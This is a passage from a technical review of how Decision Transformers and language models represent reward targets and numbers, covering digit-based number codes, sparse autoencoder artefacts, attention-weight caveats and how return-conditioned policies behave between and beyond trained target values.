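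Uncertainty about the day didn't produce vectors between days either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed on the spoke of one day and moved towards the centre. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the vectors for each day looked widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from shifts that affected all seven days equally. Subtracting those shifts left seven clusters.

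The weekday findings may not apply to reward, because weekdays are discrete, whereas a score of 70 lies between 50 and 90. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also caution that researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether these regions reliably mark the activations a model normally produces.

Their method would work better on a reward input. To get a point between two weekdays, they had to construct an artificial vector, and the high sensitivity in the gaps might partly reflect how they drew the curve. A Decision Transformer accepts any return, so researchers could raise the target step by step over a fixed stretch of play without artificial vectors. If the model formed separate states, a late-layer vector would change slowly around a few returns and quickly between them.

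### Numbers stored digit by digit

A language model told in words to aim for 70 points receives written digits, and a digit code can treat close targets as quite different. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found such a code in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each digit $d$ has its own circle:

$$\left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\right]$$

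This differs from the helix in the arithmetic studies, which also has a component that rises with the number. With only one circle per digit, the order of the numbers breaks down. Here are the distances for a two-digit code whose circles both have radius 1:

| Pair of targets | Difference | Distance in the digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 71 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 70 and 69 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 70 and 60 | 10 | 0.62 |
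| 70 and 75 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 90 and 00 | 90 | 0.62 |

In a code that represents each digit separately, a target of 70 is closer to 60 than to 69, and 90 is as close to zero as to 80. A model that relied on this code alone would need a separate rule to interpret each combination of digits.

Levy and Geva trained probes to recover numbers from the activations of Llama and Mistral. Probes that read each base-10 digit from its own circle recovered the whole number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Accuracy was much lower in any other base, and a probe that treated the whole value as one position on a circle was right less than 1% of the time. But that last test required the exact number out of 2,000 possibilities, so even a probe that estimated the number closely would fail.

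The models' mistakes also fit a digit code. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas a model that added noisy quantities would mostly miss by small amounts. When Llama compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units and 8% of the time if they differed in the hundreds, even though numbers that differ only in the hundreds are at least 100 apart.

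Levy and Geva suggest that such a code protects against noise. If a model stores 120 as a quantity, an error of 1% can turn it into 121. An equally small error on each digit's circle leaves every digit closest to its correct position, so later layers can remove the error. Any set of separate states, including states for reward, would have the same advantage, but only if the exact value matters, and a Decision Transformer rarely needs to distinguish 120 from 121.

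To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The answer changed exactly as intended in only 10–15% of cases, and came close in about half. Pushing along a single number direction gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time. So the circles affect the output, but they probably aren't the only code for the number, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

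Other studies have found information about a number's size in the same kind of activations. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number explains 55–63% of the variation in distances between number activations, compared with 8–15% for its digit count. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports linear probes that recover the logarithm almost perfectly from Mistral 7B, though only on a narrow set of prompts.

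The two kinds of code can also mix. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They predicted the ratings from the difference in size, measured on a roughly logarithmic scale, and from the edit distance, the number of digits that must be changed, added or removed to turn one number into the other. The size difference alone explained 61% of the variation, edit distance alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers weakened the effect of edit distance but did not remove it.

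This mixture can lead to wrong decisions. In one example, the researchers asked models to choose between tubes of a chemical at 685 and 791 parts per million when they needed 785. The better choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On problems of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar spelling 37% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. Spelling also strongly affected GPT-4o's similarity ratings, so a model whose ratings mix spelling and numerical value can still choose by value.

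The digit studies are relevant only to models that read their target as text. Even for those models they are imperfect evidence, because none of the experiments instructed a model to aim for a number.

### When a continuous quantity looks discrete

A network trained on words doesn't necessarily turn every continuous quantity into categories. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) examines models that take both images and text. Its test images changed in eleven steps from yellow to red, from a line to a square, and from a standing figure to a lying one. The models' representations changed across the intermediate steps in a way consistent with continuity, even though training with language could have sorted them into a few named categories. However, these representations were visual embeddings at the input to the language model, and the weekday study found that step-like changes become sharper in later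 layers.

Researchers' tools can make a smooth quantity look like separate states. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features and label each one by the inputs that activate it. Suppose a network arranges target rewards along a smooth curve, and an autoencoder has five features for that curve, centred on 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If the autoencoder can use only one of these features at a time, every target from 61 to 79 activates the "70" feature. The network then appears to have five separate states, even though it encodes reward continuously.

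Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this effect with artificial data built from shapes such as circles, spheres and line segments. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would cover a whole shape, with their strengths varying smoothly along it. This happened only when the autoencoder used about four features per input. With fewer, it broke each shape into pieces, and with many more, it spread each shape over many overlapping features. The shapes were the same each time, so the number of apparent pieces depended on how many features per input the autoencoder was set to use.

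Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for calendar years formed a smooth curve, but individual features responded only to parts of it. Some tracked the decade, and others followed the last digit, so they activated every ten years. The character-counting study had found a similar pattern, with ten features that each covered part of one continuous curve. Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model between average activations for different values of concepts such as temperature, and its outputs changed smoothly.

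This objection doesn't weaken the weekday result or Bloom's analysis, since neither relied on a sparse autoencoder. The weekday study warns of the opposite mistake, because a smooth curve drawn through seven points will look continuous whether or not the model uses the space between them. But the objection would matter if someone trained an autoencoder on a Decision Transformer and found one feature for targets near 50 and another for targets near 70. Those features would be separate states only if the whole activation stayed nearly constant within each range. If it kept changing as the target rose from 65 to 75, the autoencoder would have divided a continuous curve into pieces.

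## The view that the reward signal hardly reaches the decision

A network could keep every target reward in perfect order at the return token and still play the same way at all of them. On this view, the vector from which the model predicts its action depends almost entirely on the situation:

$$h(R, s) \approx h_0(s)$$

If the reward signal hardly reaches the decision, it matters little whether the return forms a line, a curve or a few clusters elsewhere in the network. This view can't be true of every model, because scores closely matched targets in several of the original Decision Transformer experiments. But much of the evidence for it is direct, since it comes from models with a reward input.

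### A simulated ant that overshoots every target

Tanaka and colleagues trained a standard Decision Transformer on runs with widely varying returns, recorded from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They then ran 100 episodes at each of several targets and plotted the return-to-go at every step. For every target, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, which means the robot kept collecting reward at about the same rate after it had reached the target. The return-to-go would have settled near zero if the model had eased off as it neared the target.

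Evidence for this view comes from how the first attention layer distributes its weight when it updates the current state token. Averaged over episodes, most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to return tokens. On this view, attention to states comes at the expense of returns because the weights sum to one, and the information about the target return nearly vanishes before the model chooses an action.

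The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) removes the returns from the main sequence and feeds them in through two added modules. The first is an attention layer in which states and actions can attend only to returns, so the returns receive all of the attention weight. The model multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds it to the state or action vector. The second module uses the return from the same timestep to scale and shift the normalized state or action vector, without attention.

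"Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" tested RADT on twelve robot datasets and four Atari games. For each one, it used seven targets, evenly spaced between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, and measured the average gap between target and score. On a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, the gap on Ant shrank from 23.2 points to 3.5, and the return-to-go levelled off near zero.

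The paper's introduction gives overall error reductions of 54.9% for the robots and 34.4% for Atari, but its results section gives 44.6% and 65.5%, which fit its tables much better. The introduction's figures are close to the share of the error that remained, so they may be that share, mislabeled as a reduction. The 65.5% figure for Atari depends heavily on one game, Qbert, where the standard model's error was 184 points. Without Qbert, the reduction is about 49%.

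Yang and Zhang later found a smaller advantage for RADT. They swept the target across the benchmark's full range of returns and used root-mean-square error, which penalizes large misses more heavily. The average error over nine robot datasets was 18.6 for RADT and 21.4 for the standard model. RADT did worse on one dataset for HalfCheetah, a robot on which they found existing models almost insensitive to the target. Its error there was 50.2, compared with 30.9 for the standard model.

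### Why a model might learn to ignore its target

A Decision Transformer is trained only to predict the recorded action. The return helps with this if it carries information that the model can't infer from past states and actions. It often indicates how good the recorded player was, but the model can also infer that from the player's past moves.

Suppose half of the recorded games come from a skilled player, who picks the better of two moves 90% of the time, and half from a poor player, who picks it 30% of the time. Suppose the return identifies the player exactly. Before the first move, the return is very useful. But each good move is three times as likely to come from the skilled player, so after three good moves in a row the odds are already 27 to 1 that the player is skilled. The table shows how much knowing the return still lowers the prediction loss on average, in bits.

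| Past moves the model can see | Reduction in loss from the return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.296 |
| 1 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.001 |

After 20 moves, the return is about 0.3% as useful as it was at the start. Real returns carry more information than this, since they also reflect luck and how much of the game remains, and real players vary from move to move. Still, a network trained this way would gain little from using the return in most training positions.

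An episode's history can reveal its return. Chen and colleagues trained a variant of the Decision Transformer to predict the return instead of receiving it as input, in a task where an agent must pick up a key and later reach a door. The variant updated its prediction throughout the episode, and its attention concentrated on steps near those two events.

Chess provides an analogy, in which a model infers players' skill from their moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in records of human games, with no ratings or rewards in the input. A linear probe on the larger model could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The model also used this information. When games began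 with 20 random moves, it won 16.7% of them against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, and adding a vector for high skill to its activations raised that to 43.2%. The initial win rate may have been low because the random moves resembled weak play, so the model predicted more of it.

The chess model had no target, so the experiment can't show whether an estimate of the player's skill would override a target. If a Decision Transformer did form such an estimate, that could cause trouble once the model played for itself, because the estimate would then be based on the model's own moves. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this general problem as a delusion, in which a sequence model treats its own actions as evidence about the task. The problem arises when a hidden factor, here the player's skill, influenced the recorded actions.

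In the two-player example, a model that ignored the return and sampled each move from its predictions would behave exactly as if it had picked one of the two players at random and imitated that player for the whole game. Half of its games would be skilled and half poor, whatever target the user set.

A model may also neglect the target for a simpler reason, which is that copying the previous action can predict the next one well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies programs that learn by imitating an expert, and gives a driving example in which repeating the previous action correctly predicts all but one of the expert's actions. The paper suggests that this shortcut appears when successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can recover past actions from its input. A Decision Transformer can meet both conditions, since it receives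 its past actions directly and a robot's movements often change little from one step to the next. The imitators in the paper had no reward input, so this evidence also applies to reward conditioning only by analogy.

### Earlier returns are redundant, but the latest one need not be

One mathematical result might seem to show that the return is useless. It is the proof that led Wang and colleagues, in *Decoupling Return-to-Go*, to remove the older returns from the model's input. Because successive returns differ only by a past reward, a window of $k$ returns holds the same information as the latest return and the past rewards:

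$$(\hat{R}_{t-k+1}, \ldots, \hat{R}_t) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; (\hat{R}_t,\; r_{t-k+1}, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

Next, they assume the standard model of decisions under incomplete information. In that model, an agent's best estimate of the current situation, called its belief state, depends on past observations and actions but not on past rewards. Once the agent has that estimate, the past rewards add nothing, and the rule for choosing an action $a_t$ simplifies to

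$$\pi(a_t \mid \hat{R}_t,\; o_{t-k+1}, \ldots, o_t,\; a_{t-k+1}, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

where $o$ stands for an observation. The latest return, $\hat{R}_t$, is still there. The proof removes only the returns before it, so it gives no reason to think that the model can do without a target.

It also concerns what an ideal agent needs, which can differ from what a trained network uses. Every return in the window depends on the user's target, so a network could get the target from an older return token. Wang and colleagues hid the older returns from a standard model, and its scores on nine robot datasets changed by only −0.7 to +1.5 points. However, they tested only targets meant to produce the best possible performance.

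The assumption about past rewards can fail. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang and colleagues used tasks with a simulated robotic hand, where the reward can jump after a tiny change in the situation. Such a jump can mark an important event that is barely visible in the observations. On these tasks, letting the model attend to the whole sequence of returns worked better than combining each state with only its own return.

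The redundancy result also affects how to interpret the attention measurements, because 19 of the 20 return tokens in a 20-step window may be unnecessary. A model could therefore follow its target perfectly while giving most return tokens almost no attention weight, as long as it read the latest one.

### What attention weights leave out

The main objection to the attention evidence is that a weight is only half of what determines a token's contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head at token $i$ as

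$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head takes from it. If a return token has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 8, its contribution has length 0.4. A state token with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.6 contributes only 0.3, despite having ten times the weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in BERT. Earlier studies had reported that BERT gives very large attention weights to the token that marks the end of a passage. But the heads with the largest weights on this token tended to take the shortest vectors from it (the rank correlation was −0.69), so its contribution was small. Vector lengths, unlike the weights, also varied with how common a word was. The formula applies to any transformer, but researchers would have to measure whether return tokens have unusually long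 vectors.

The relevant measure for steering is how much the return token's contribution changes when the target changes. The contribution's length can mislead because, with a linear reward embedding, part of the token's vector comes from the offset $b$, which is the same for every target. A long vector made up mostly of $b$ would contribute a lot to the output without helping the model distinguish a target of 50 from one of 90.

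First-layer attention weights also miss some of the routes by which information about the return can reach the state token. It can arrive in a later layer, or indirectly through an earlier state or action token. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which also reports low first-layer weights on returns, mentions another reason for caution. An earlier study replaced the attention parameters of a model trained on one robot with those of a model trained on another, and performance hardly dropped.

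RADT's results only partly address this objection. They show that routing the return differently can make a model follow its target more closely, even with the same data and training loss. But Tanaka and colleagues also tested stripped-down versions of RADT, and these results suggest that low attention was not the main problem. The table shows the tracking error on four robot datasets as a fraction of the standard model's error.

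| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to returns only | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| The same, with the learned scale | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Scaling and shifting by the return, without attention to returns | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Full RADT | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

In the first version, a dedicated attention layer puts all its weight on returns, yet the error falls by only 1% to 26%. Adding the learned scale helps much more on three of the four robots. The scale changes the size of the returns' contribution, which attention weights do not measure. But it also depends on the current situation and adds parameters, so size may not fully explain the improvement. The version without attention to returns performs better than both.

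Choosing among candidate actions can also improve tracking, without giving returns more attention. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor tracking to training data that covers some levels of return much better than others. Its model proposes several actions, estimates the return each would lead to, and takes the one whose estimate is closest to the target. Without this check, the model's average error on one HalfCheetah dataset rose from 16.2 to 26.2.

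A more direct way to measure the return's influence is to change it and observe the result. Kim and colleagues took a standard Decision Transformer trained on data from Hopper, the one-legged robot, and set every return in its input to zero. A return-to-go of zero sets a target of no further reward, so a model that followed its target should have performed much worse. Performance dropped only a little. It dropped about as little when they zeroed the past actions instead, which is evidence against the idea that this model mainly copies its previous action.

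They repeated the test on their own model, which replaces attention with fixed filters that combine each token with those from the current and previous timesteps. Zeroing the returns cut this model's performance by more than 40%. Both tests used the same data, so the data alone can't explain why zeroing the returns had little effect on the standard model.

However, a model that needs a plausible return in its input to perform well may still not produce a middling score when the user asks for one. On the same Hopper dataset, Tanaka and colleagues measured an average tracking error of 13.1 points for the filter-based model, not far below the standard model's 16.3, while RADT's was 6.5.

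## Whether behaviour holds between and beyond the trained values

A model can follow every target that was common in its training data and still go wrong on a new one. Suppose it learned only from games that scored 50 or 90. A target of 70 falls in a gap inside the trained range, while a target of 120 lies outside it. The four views make different predictions:

| View | Target of 70 | Target of 120 |
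|---|---|---|
| One direction | Play between the two trained levels | Stronger play, until the signal saturates |
| Curve | Intermediate play, if the network has filled in the curve | Hard to predict, since nothing fixes where the curve goes next |
| Separate states | The play for 50 or the play for 90 | The play for 90 |
| Little effect | The same play as at any target | The same play as at any target |

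Three of the four views are consistent with play at 120 looking just like play at 90, so results from a gap between trained values are more informative. But few experiments leave such a gap, because most either keep some examples of every intermediate value in the training data or test only outside the trained range.

### Targets inside the range

Saito and colleagues compared their caption model, whose graded input mixes two endpoint vectors, with models that use a table of separate vectors. They trained both kinds on COCO, a collection of short image captions. For the table, they sorted captions into 5, 20 or 100 groups by length, by descriptiveness and by word rarity, and gave each group its own learned vector. CIDEr and METEOR measure how closely the generated captions match human ones.

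| Measure | 5 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups | Two endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length mismatch (lower is better) | 13.8 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| CIDEr | 110 | 105 | 103 | 112 |
| METEOR | 37.8 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 37.8 |

With a table, finer control lowers quality because each of 100 vectors learns from only a small share of the captions, whereas nearly every caption helps to train the two endpoints. The abstract reports a 506% reduction in length error, which is impossible. That figure seems to be the percentage by which 9.7 exceeds 1.6, and the actual reduction is 84%. The units of the error are also unclear, since COCO captions average 15 tokens and an average miss of 13.8 tokens would be almost a whole caption.

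The comparison favours a graded input over a lookup table for fine control, and it applies to reward by analogy. Saito and colleagues withheld no band of lengths from training, so the comparison doesn't test behaviour in a gap between trained lengths.

Training only at the extremes comes closer to a gap test. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B for each of five style attributes. For formality, one copy learned from informal text and the other from formal text. If $\Delta_-$ and $\Delta_+$ are the changes that fine-tuning made to the original weights $\theta_0$, the user picks a number $\alpha$ and runs the model with the weights

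$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_- + \alpha\,\Delta_+$$

No model was trained at $\alpha = 0.5$. The researchers generated three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts and scored them with a classifier for the attribute. As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, the average score rose smoothly for all five attributes. The rise was nearly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, but levelled off near one or both ends for sentiment and humour. The mixed models also predicted ordinary text at least as well as the worse of their two endpoints.

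The one-direction view would predict the same result for a gap between trained values. The analogy is weaker, though, because $\alpha$ sets how weights are mixed and is never an input to the network. The scores are also averages, which could hide a model that switches between two distinct styles.

*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave an early result for policies, though its agent did not use a transformer. It tested whether such agents respond to the requested return or simply follow the best policy they have learned. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the requested return and the average return over 100 episodes had a correlation of about 0.98. The agent could still play worse on request, even though the later stages of training mostly used episodes with near-maximum returns. Some agents did not produce very low returns when asked to.

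Pei and colleagues removed the best runs from two robot datasets, one for Hopper and one for Walker, which left little data at some levels of return. They then swept the target return across the range and past the highest remaining return. The Decision Transformer often missed targets where data was sparse. A transformer trained to fill in missing parts of an episode usually came closer, and their own model, which checks candidate actions against the target, came closest.

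This direct evidence counts against the simplest form of the one-direction view. If the network had learned one smooth rule from returns to actions, the well-covered returns on either side should have determined its behaviour in between. The misses look more like those of the grid-world agent that merged a target of 0.3 with 0.8. But there was a little training data in these regions, and poor play there could also reflect too few examples of how to reach those scores.

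Their analysis of the checking step shows what a gap does to control. Let $\rho$ be the distance from the target to the true value of the nearest candidate action, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the estimated values. The value of the chosen action then misses the target by at most

$$\rho + 2\epsilon$$

If the target is 70, the candidates are worth 50, 68 and 90, and the estimates are accurate to within 3, the chosen action is worth between 62 and 78. But if the transformer generates only actions worth 50 or 90, every choice misses by 20, however good the estimates are. In practice, alignment with the target improved as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 300. So the transformer could produce suitable actions, but did not reliably do so from a single request. Some of the variety among candidates may come from random sampling, since the model draws each one from a distribution.

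Even with the checking step, low targets were hard to match. In an illustrative maze task, targets of 10, 40 and 80 led to returns of 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The returns rose with the targets, but the lowest return was nearly four times its target.

### Longer sentences than any in training

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also went beyond the trained range, setting $\alpha$ below 0 and above 1. Many of the style scores kept following the trend until $\alpha$ reached about −1 or 2, one full interval past each end. If the two endpoints were targets of 50 and 90, this range would run from about 10 to 130. Farther out, the scores changed erratically, and the models quickly became worse at predicting ordinary text.

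The classic test for numbers that enter a network as inputs is by Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*. They trained language models on sentences of up to 20 words, with the desired length attached to every token, and then asked for 21 to 30 words. They fed in the length in four ways: as a learned vector for each value, as a sinusoidal code, as the raw number, and as a vector containing many copies of that number. These are the results for the transformer, with the typical miss computed as the square root of the mean squared error:

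| Length input | Exact length, trained range | Exact length, 21 to 30 | Typical miss, 21 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | 82.0% | 11.1% | 13.3 words |
| Sinusoidal code | 80.0% | 13.3% | 8.5 words |
| Raw number | 81.0% | 62.2% | 0.7 words |
| Repeated number | 49.5% | 7.8% | 5.8 words |

Learned vectors fail because training never adjusts the vector for 25 if no sentence has 25 words, so the model receives an essentially random vector. The sinusoidal code gives 25 a place on a curve, but the later layers had never learned to use that part of it. The raw number did far better, and when it missed, it was usually off by one word. On its own, this row would be good evidence that a graded input works beyond the values seen in training.

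The repeated number makes that conclusion hard to keep. It contains no information that the single number lacks. If a linear layer reads $d$ copies of a length $L$ with weights $w_1, \ldots, w_d$, its output is

$$w_1L + w_2L + \cdots + w_dL = (w_1 + \cdots + w_d)\,L$$

Repeating the input before a linear layer adds no new functions either, because a single copy with one weight can produce the same output. Both versions amount to a linear embedding of the length, yet one matched the exact length in 62.2% of cases and the other in 7.8%. The form of the input therefore can't determine whether the model extrapolates.

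Repetition does change training. Each copy's weight receives the same update, so the sum of the weights moves $d$ times as far in one step. If the starting weights are random and independent, the sum also starts about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick expected repetition to help because more weights give the network more chances to start from a useful value. It did help in a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, where accuracy on the longer lengths was 100% with the repeated number and 93.3% with the single one. Layer normalization may explain the contrast, because many copies of a large number take up more of the vector that a transformer rescales, but the study did not test this.

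The 62.2% did not carry over to other tests in the same study. When a transformer trained on lengths from 7 to 30 had to write fewer than 7 words, the raw number never gave the exact length, while the repeated number did so in 8.3% of tests. In a paraphrasing task, the raw number reached only 1.1% on lengths from 21 to 30, and only 14.7% even inside the trained range. The repeated number did best at controlling how far a paraphrase departs from the original, and at producing the most negative reviews after training on milder ones. The study doesn't report how much results vary across training runs. The four accuracies for 21 to 30 words in the table above are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests about 90 generated sentences per setting in that test. That is enough to separate 62% from 8% for two particular networks, but not to predict how another network with the same design would perform.

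Length also has an advantage over reward. The models received a running count of the words written so far, so they could learn to stop when the count matched the target. That rule is the same at 25 words as at 15, and the difference between the count and the target falls back within the trained range as the sentence ends. A return-to-go counts down in a similar way, but it never reaches zero if no play can earn the requested reward. Suppose the best recorded game scored 90, which is about the most any play can earn, and a user requests 150. Even after a perfect game, the model reaches the last move with a return-to-go of about 60, a value that was common at the start of the training games but never occurred at the end of one.

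### Asking a policy for more reward than the data contains

People who use return-conditioned policies routinely request returns above those in the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective does not constrain what a policy does at returns far above the data. Two networks could fit the same recorded games equally well but respond to an extreme target in opposite ways.

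Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found such a difference between the Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler policy that reads only the current state and the desired reward. They tested both on three datasets for the Walker robot, raising the target above the best return in each dataset. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed roughly level on all three. RvS was fairly steady on the two better datasets, but on the weakest, where most runs scored low, its performance dropped sharply soon after the target passed the dataset's maximum.

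They also tested both policies conditioned on an expert's return on nine datasets. The table shows scores for four of them, where 100 is expert performance. "Medium" data comes from a moderately good agent, and "replay" data is the experience stored while training an agent to that level. The last column shows RvS after a correction described below.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | RvS | RvS with the correction |
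|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.5 | 16.2 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 34.5 | −0.4 | 40.4 |
| Walker, replay | 53.4 | 54.0 | 72.8 |
| Hopper, replay | 56.4 | 87.7 | 87.7 |

RvS collapsed on HalfCheetah but beat the Decision Transformer by 31 points on Hopper, so a model that responds steadily to excessively high targets doesn't necessarily perform better. The expert's return may also exceed the returns in the data by different amounts in these datasets.

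Part of the contrast may come from the different inputs the two policies receive. RvS receives the average reward needed per remaining step, which can grow very large when the target is out of reach. Suppose a robot earns 3 per step in a 1,000-step episode with a target of 5,000. The RvS input starts at 5, but with ten steps left the robot still needs 2,030, so the input has risen to 203. The Decision Transformer's input, the return-to-go, falls from 5,000 to 2,030 over the same period.

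Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture instead. They suggest that the Decision Transformer copes with unfamiliar return values because its attention layers can ignore the return token, while RvS has to process the return together with the state. To test this, they built DT-Concat, a variant that joins the state and the return into one token at every step. It uses the ordinary return-to-go, so the exploding average can't affect its results. Its performance followed the target closely and fell quickly once the target left the range of the data.

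The experiment is the best evidence that the standard model's response is flat because the model ignores the return. It also shows that a transformer can be sensitive to its target and fragile for the same reason. On this account, there is a trade-off between tracking the target closely inside the trained range and behaving safely outside it.

DT-Concat could still learn to ignore the return by giving it a weight of zero within the joint token, so the claim that it can't is too strong. However, it can't ignore the return at some values while using it at others. Layer normalization could also explain why the robot fails at huge targets, if the variant keeps the normalization in the released code. In the earlier example, suppose the offset of length 2 is the state's contribution to a joint token. Its coordinate after normalization is 0.707 at a return of 2 and only 0.100 at a return of 20.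 A huge target would shrink the state's contribution so much that the network would have little information about the robot's position, and the robot would fail. In the standard model, the return doesn't shrink the state this way because the state has its own token.

The correction for RvS has two parts. The first trains the model more often on high-scoring runs, which alone was not enough to prevent the drop. The second takes runs from the top 5%, adds a random amount to their returns so that the initial target is at least as high as the best return in the data, and trains the model to choose the recorded actions. In effect, the model learns to act as in the best runs whenever the target is too high to reach. The average score over the nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5.

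Capping targets at the highest return in the data would be a simpler remedy, but the best target for uncorrected RvS varied, and on one Walker dataset it was 80% of that maximum. A cap would also prevent the model from exceeding the returns in the data. With targets at five times the dataset's maximum, corrected RvS beat the best recorded return in the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, as the original Decision Transformer had done in Seaquest.

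Work from 2026 does little to settle the question. In *DecisionLLM*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fed returns through a linear layer into a language model that steers a ball through a maze. When they removed the lowest-scoring episodes from its training data, the model obtained higher returns, particularly at high targets such as 140 and 280. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang and colleagues state that targets that are too high or too low generally harm a Decision Transformer, but they don't measure the effect. Their own experiments suggest that some models still perform well with very high targets. For Hopper, they set a target of 7,200, twice the higher target in the original code, and their model still scored 99.4 on one dataset.

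A network can represent a high target correctly and still get worse results than it does with a lower one. Suppose one move always earns 60, and another earns 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In the recorded games, every score of 100 followed the risky move. A model that has learned this perfectly will choose the safe move when the target is 60 and the risky move when it is 100, so raising the target lowers its average return from 60 to 10.

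### Robustness or indifference

If a model keeps playing equally well at any target above the maximum, at least four different things could be going on inside it.

A model that still plays well when given an excessive target may be robust, using the target within the trained range and playing as well as it can when the target is too high. Corrected RvS learns to do this explicitly. Alternatively, the model may be unaffected by the target and play the same way at every value. Yang and Zhang found large gaps between target and achieved returns in several kinds of Decision Transformer and concluded that the return has only a marginal role in the model's decisions.

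Saturation is another possibility. If layer normalization maps all high returns to nearly the same vector, even a model that uses its target return faithfully can't distinguish between high targets.

The model may also encode the target correctly but have no better action to produce. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) tested this in a single situation where the best action was missing from the data. Methods that estimate the value of actions found actions outside the data, but the Decision Transformer had only a limited ability to do so. A model trained to imitate recorded moves may represent a target of 120 at the right point on its line and still play as it does at 90.

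Scores for targets inside the trained range can show whether a model uses its target at all. It does if the score rises with the target up to the dataset's maximum and then levels off, but not if the score is flat throughout. For Walker, the original Decision Transformer experiments found that scores matched targets almost perfectly, so the flat stretch that Nguyen and colleagues observed there more likely reflects robustness or saturation than insensitivity to the target. For HalfCheetah, later work found existing models almost insensitive to the target, so a steady score at an expert's return is weak evidence of robustness.

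Telling robustness from saturation requires looking inside the network. If attention filters out unfamiliar returns, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, the weight on the return tokens should fall as the target passes the maximum. If the signal saturates, that weight could stay the same, but the return token's vector would stop changing as the target rises.

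## Whether an ordered representation is one the model uses

In a Decision Transformer, the return token's vector after the last layer can't affect any action, because no attention layer remains to carry its contents to a state token. A probe might still read the return from that vector perfectly, so an ordered representation of the return can exist where the model can't use it.

Elsewhere in a network, experiments are the only way to tell whether the model uses what a probe finds. Nearly all of these experiments are on language models and test numbers, durations or the chance of a correct answer instead of a target reward, so their results apply to a reward input only by analogy.

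### Models that encode the larger number but name the wrong one

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tests seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. In Mistral 7B, a linear probe for the logarithm of each number reached an $R^2$ above 0.998 on these artificial questions, with a typical error of 2.3%. On numbers in arXiv papers, the $R^2$ was 0.51 and the typical error was 19%.

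The researchers also trained a probe on the last token of the question to predict which number was larger, and compared its prediction with the model's own answer. The last column shows each model's answers after fine-tuning on the task.

| Model | Probe | Model's answer | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% |
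| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% |
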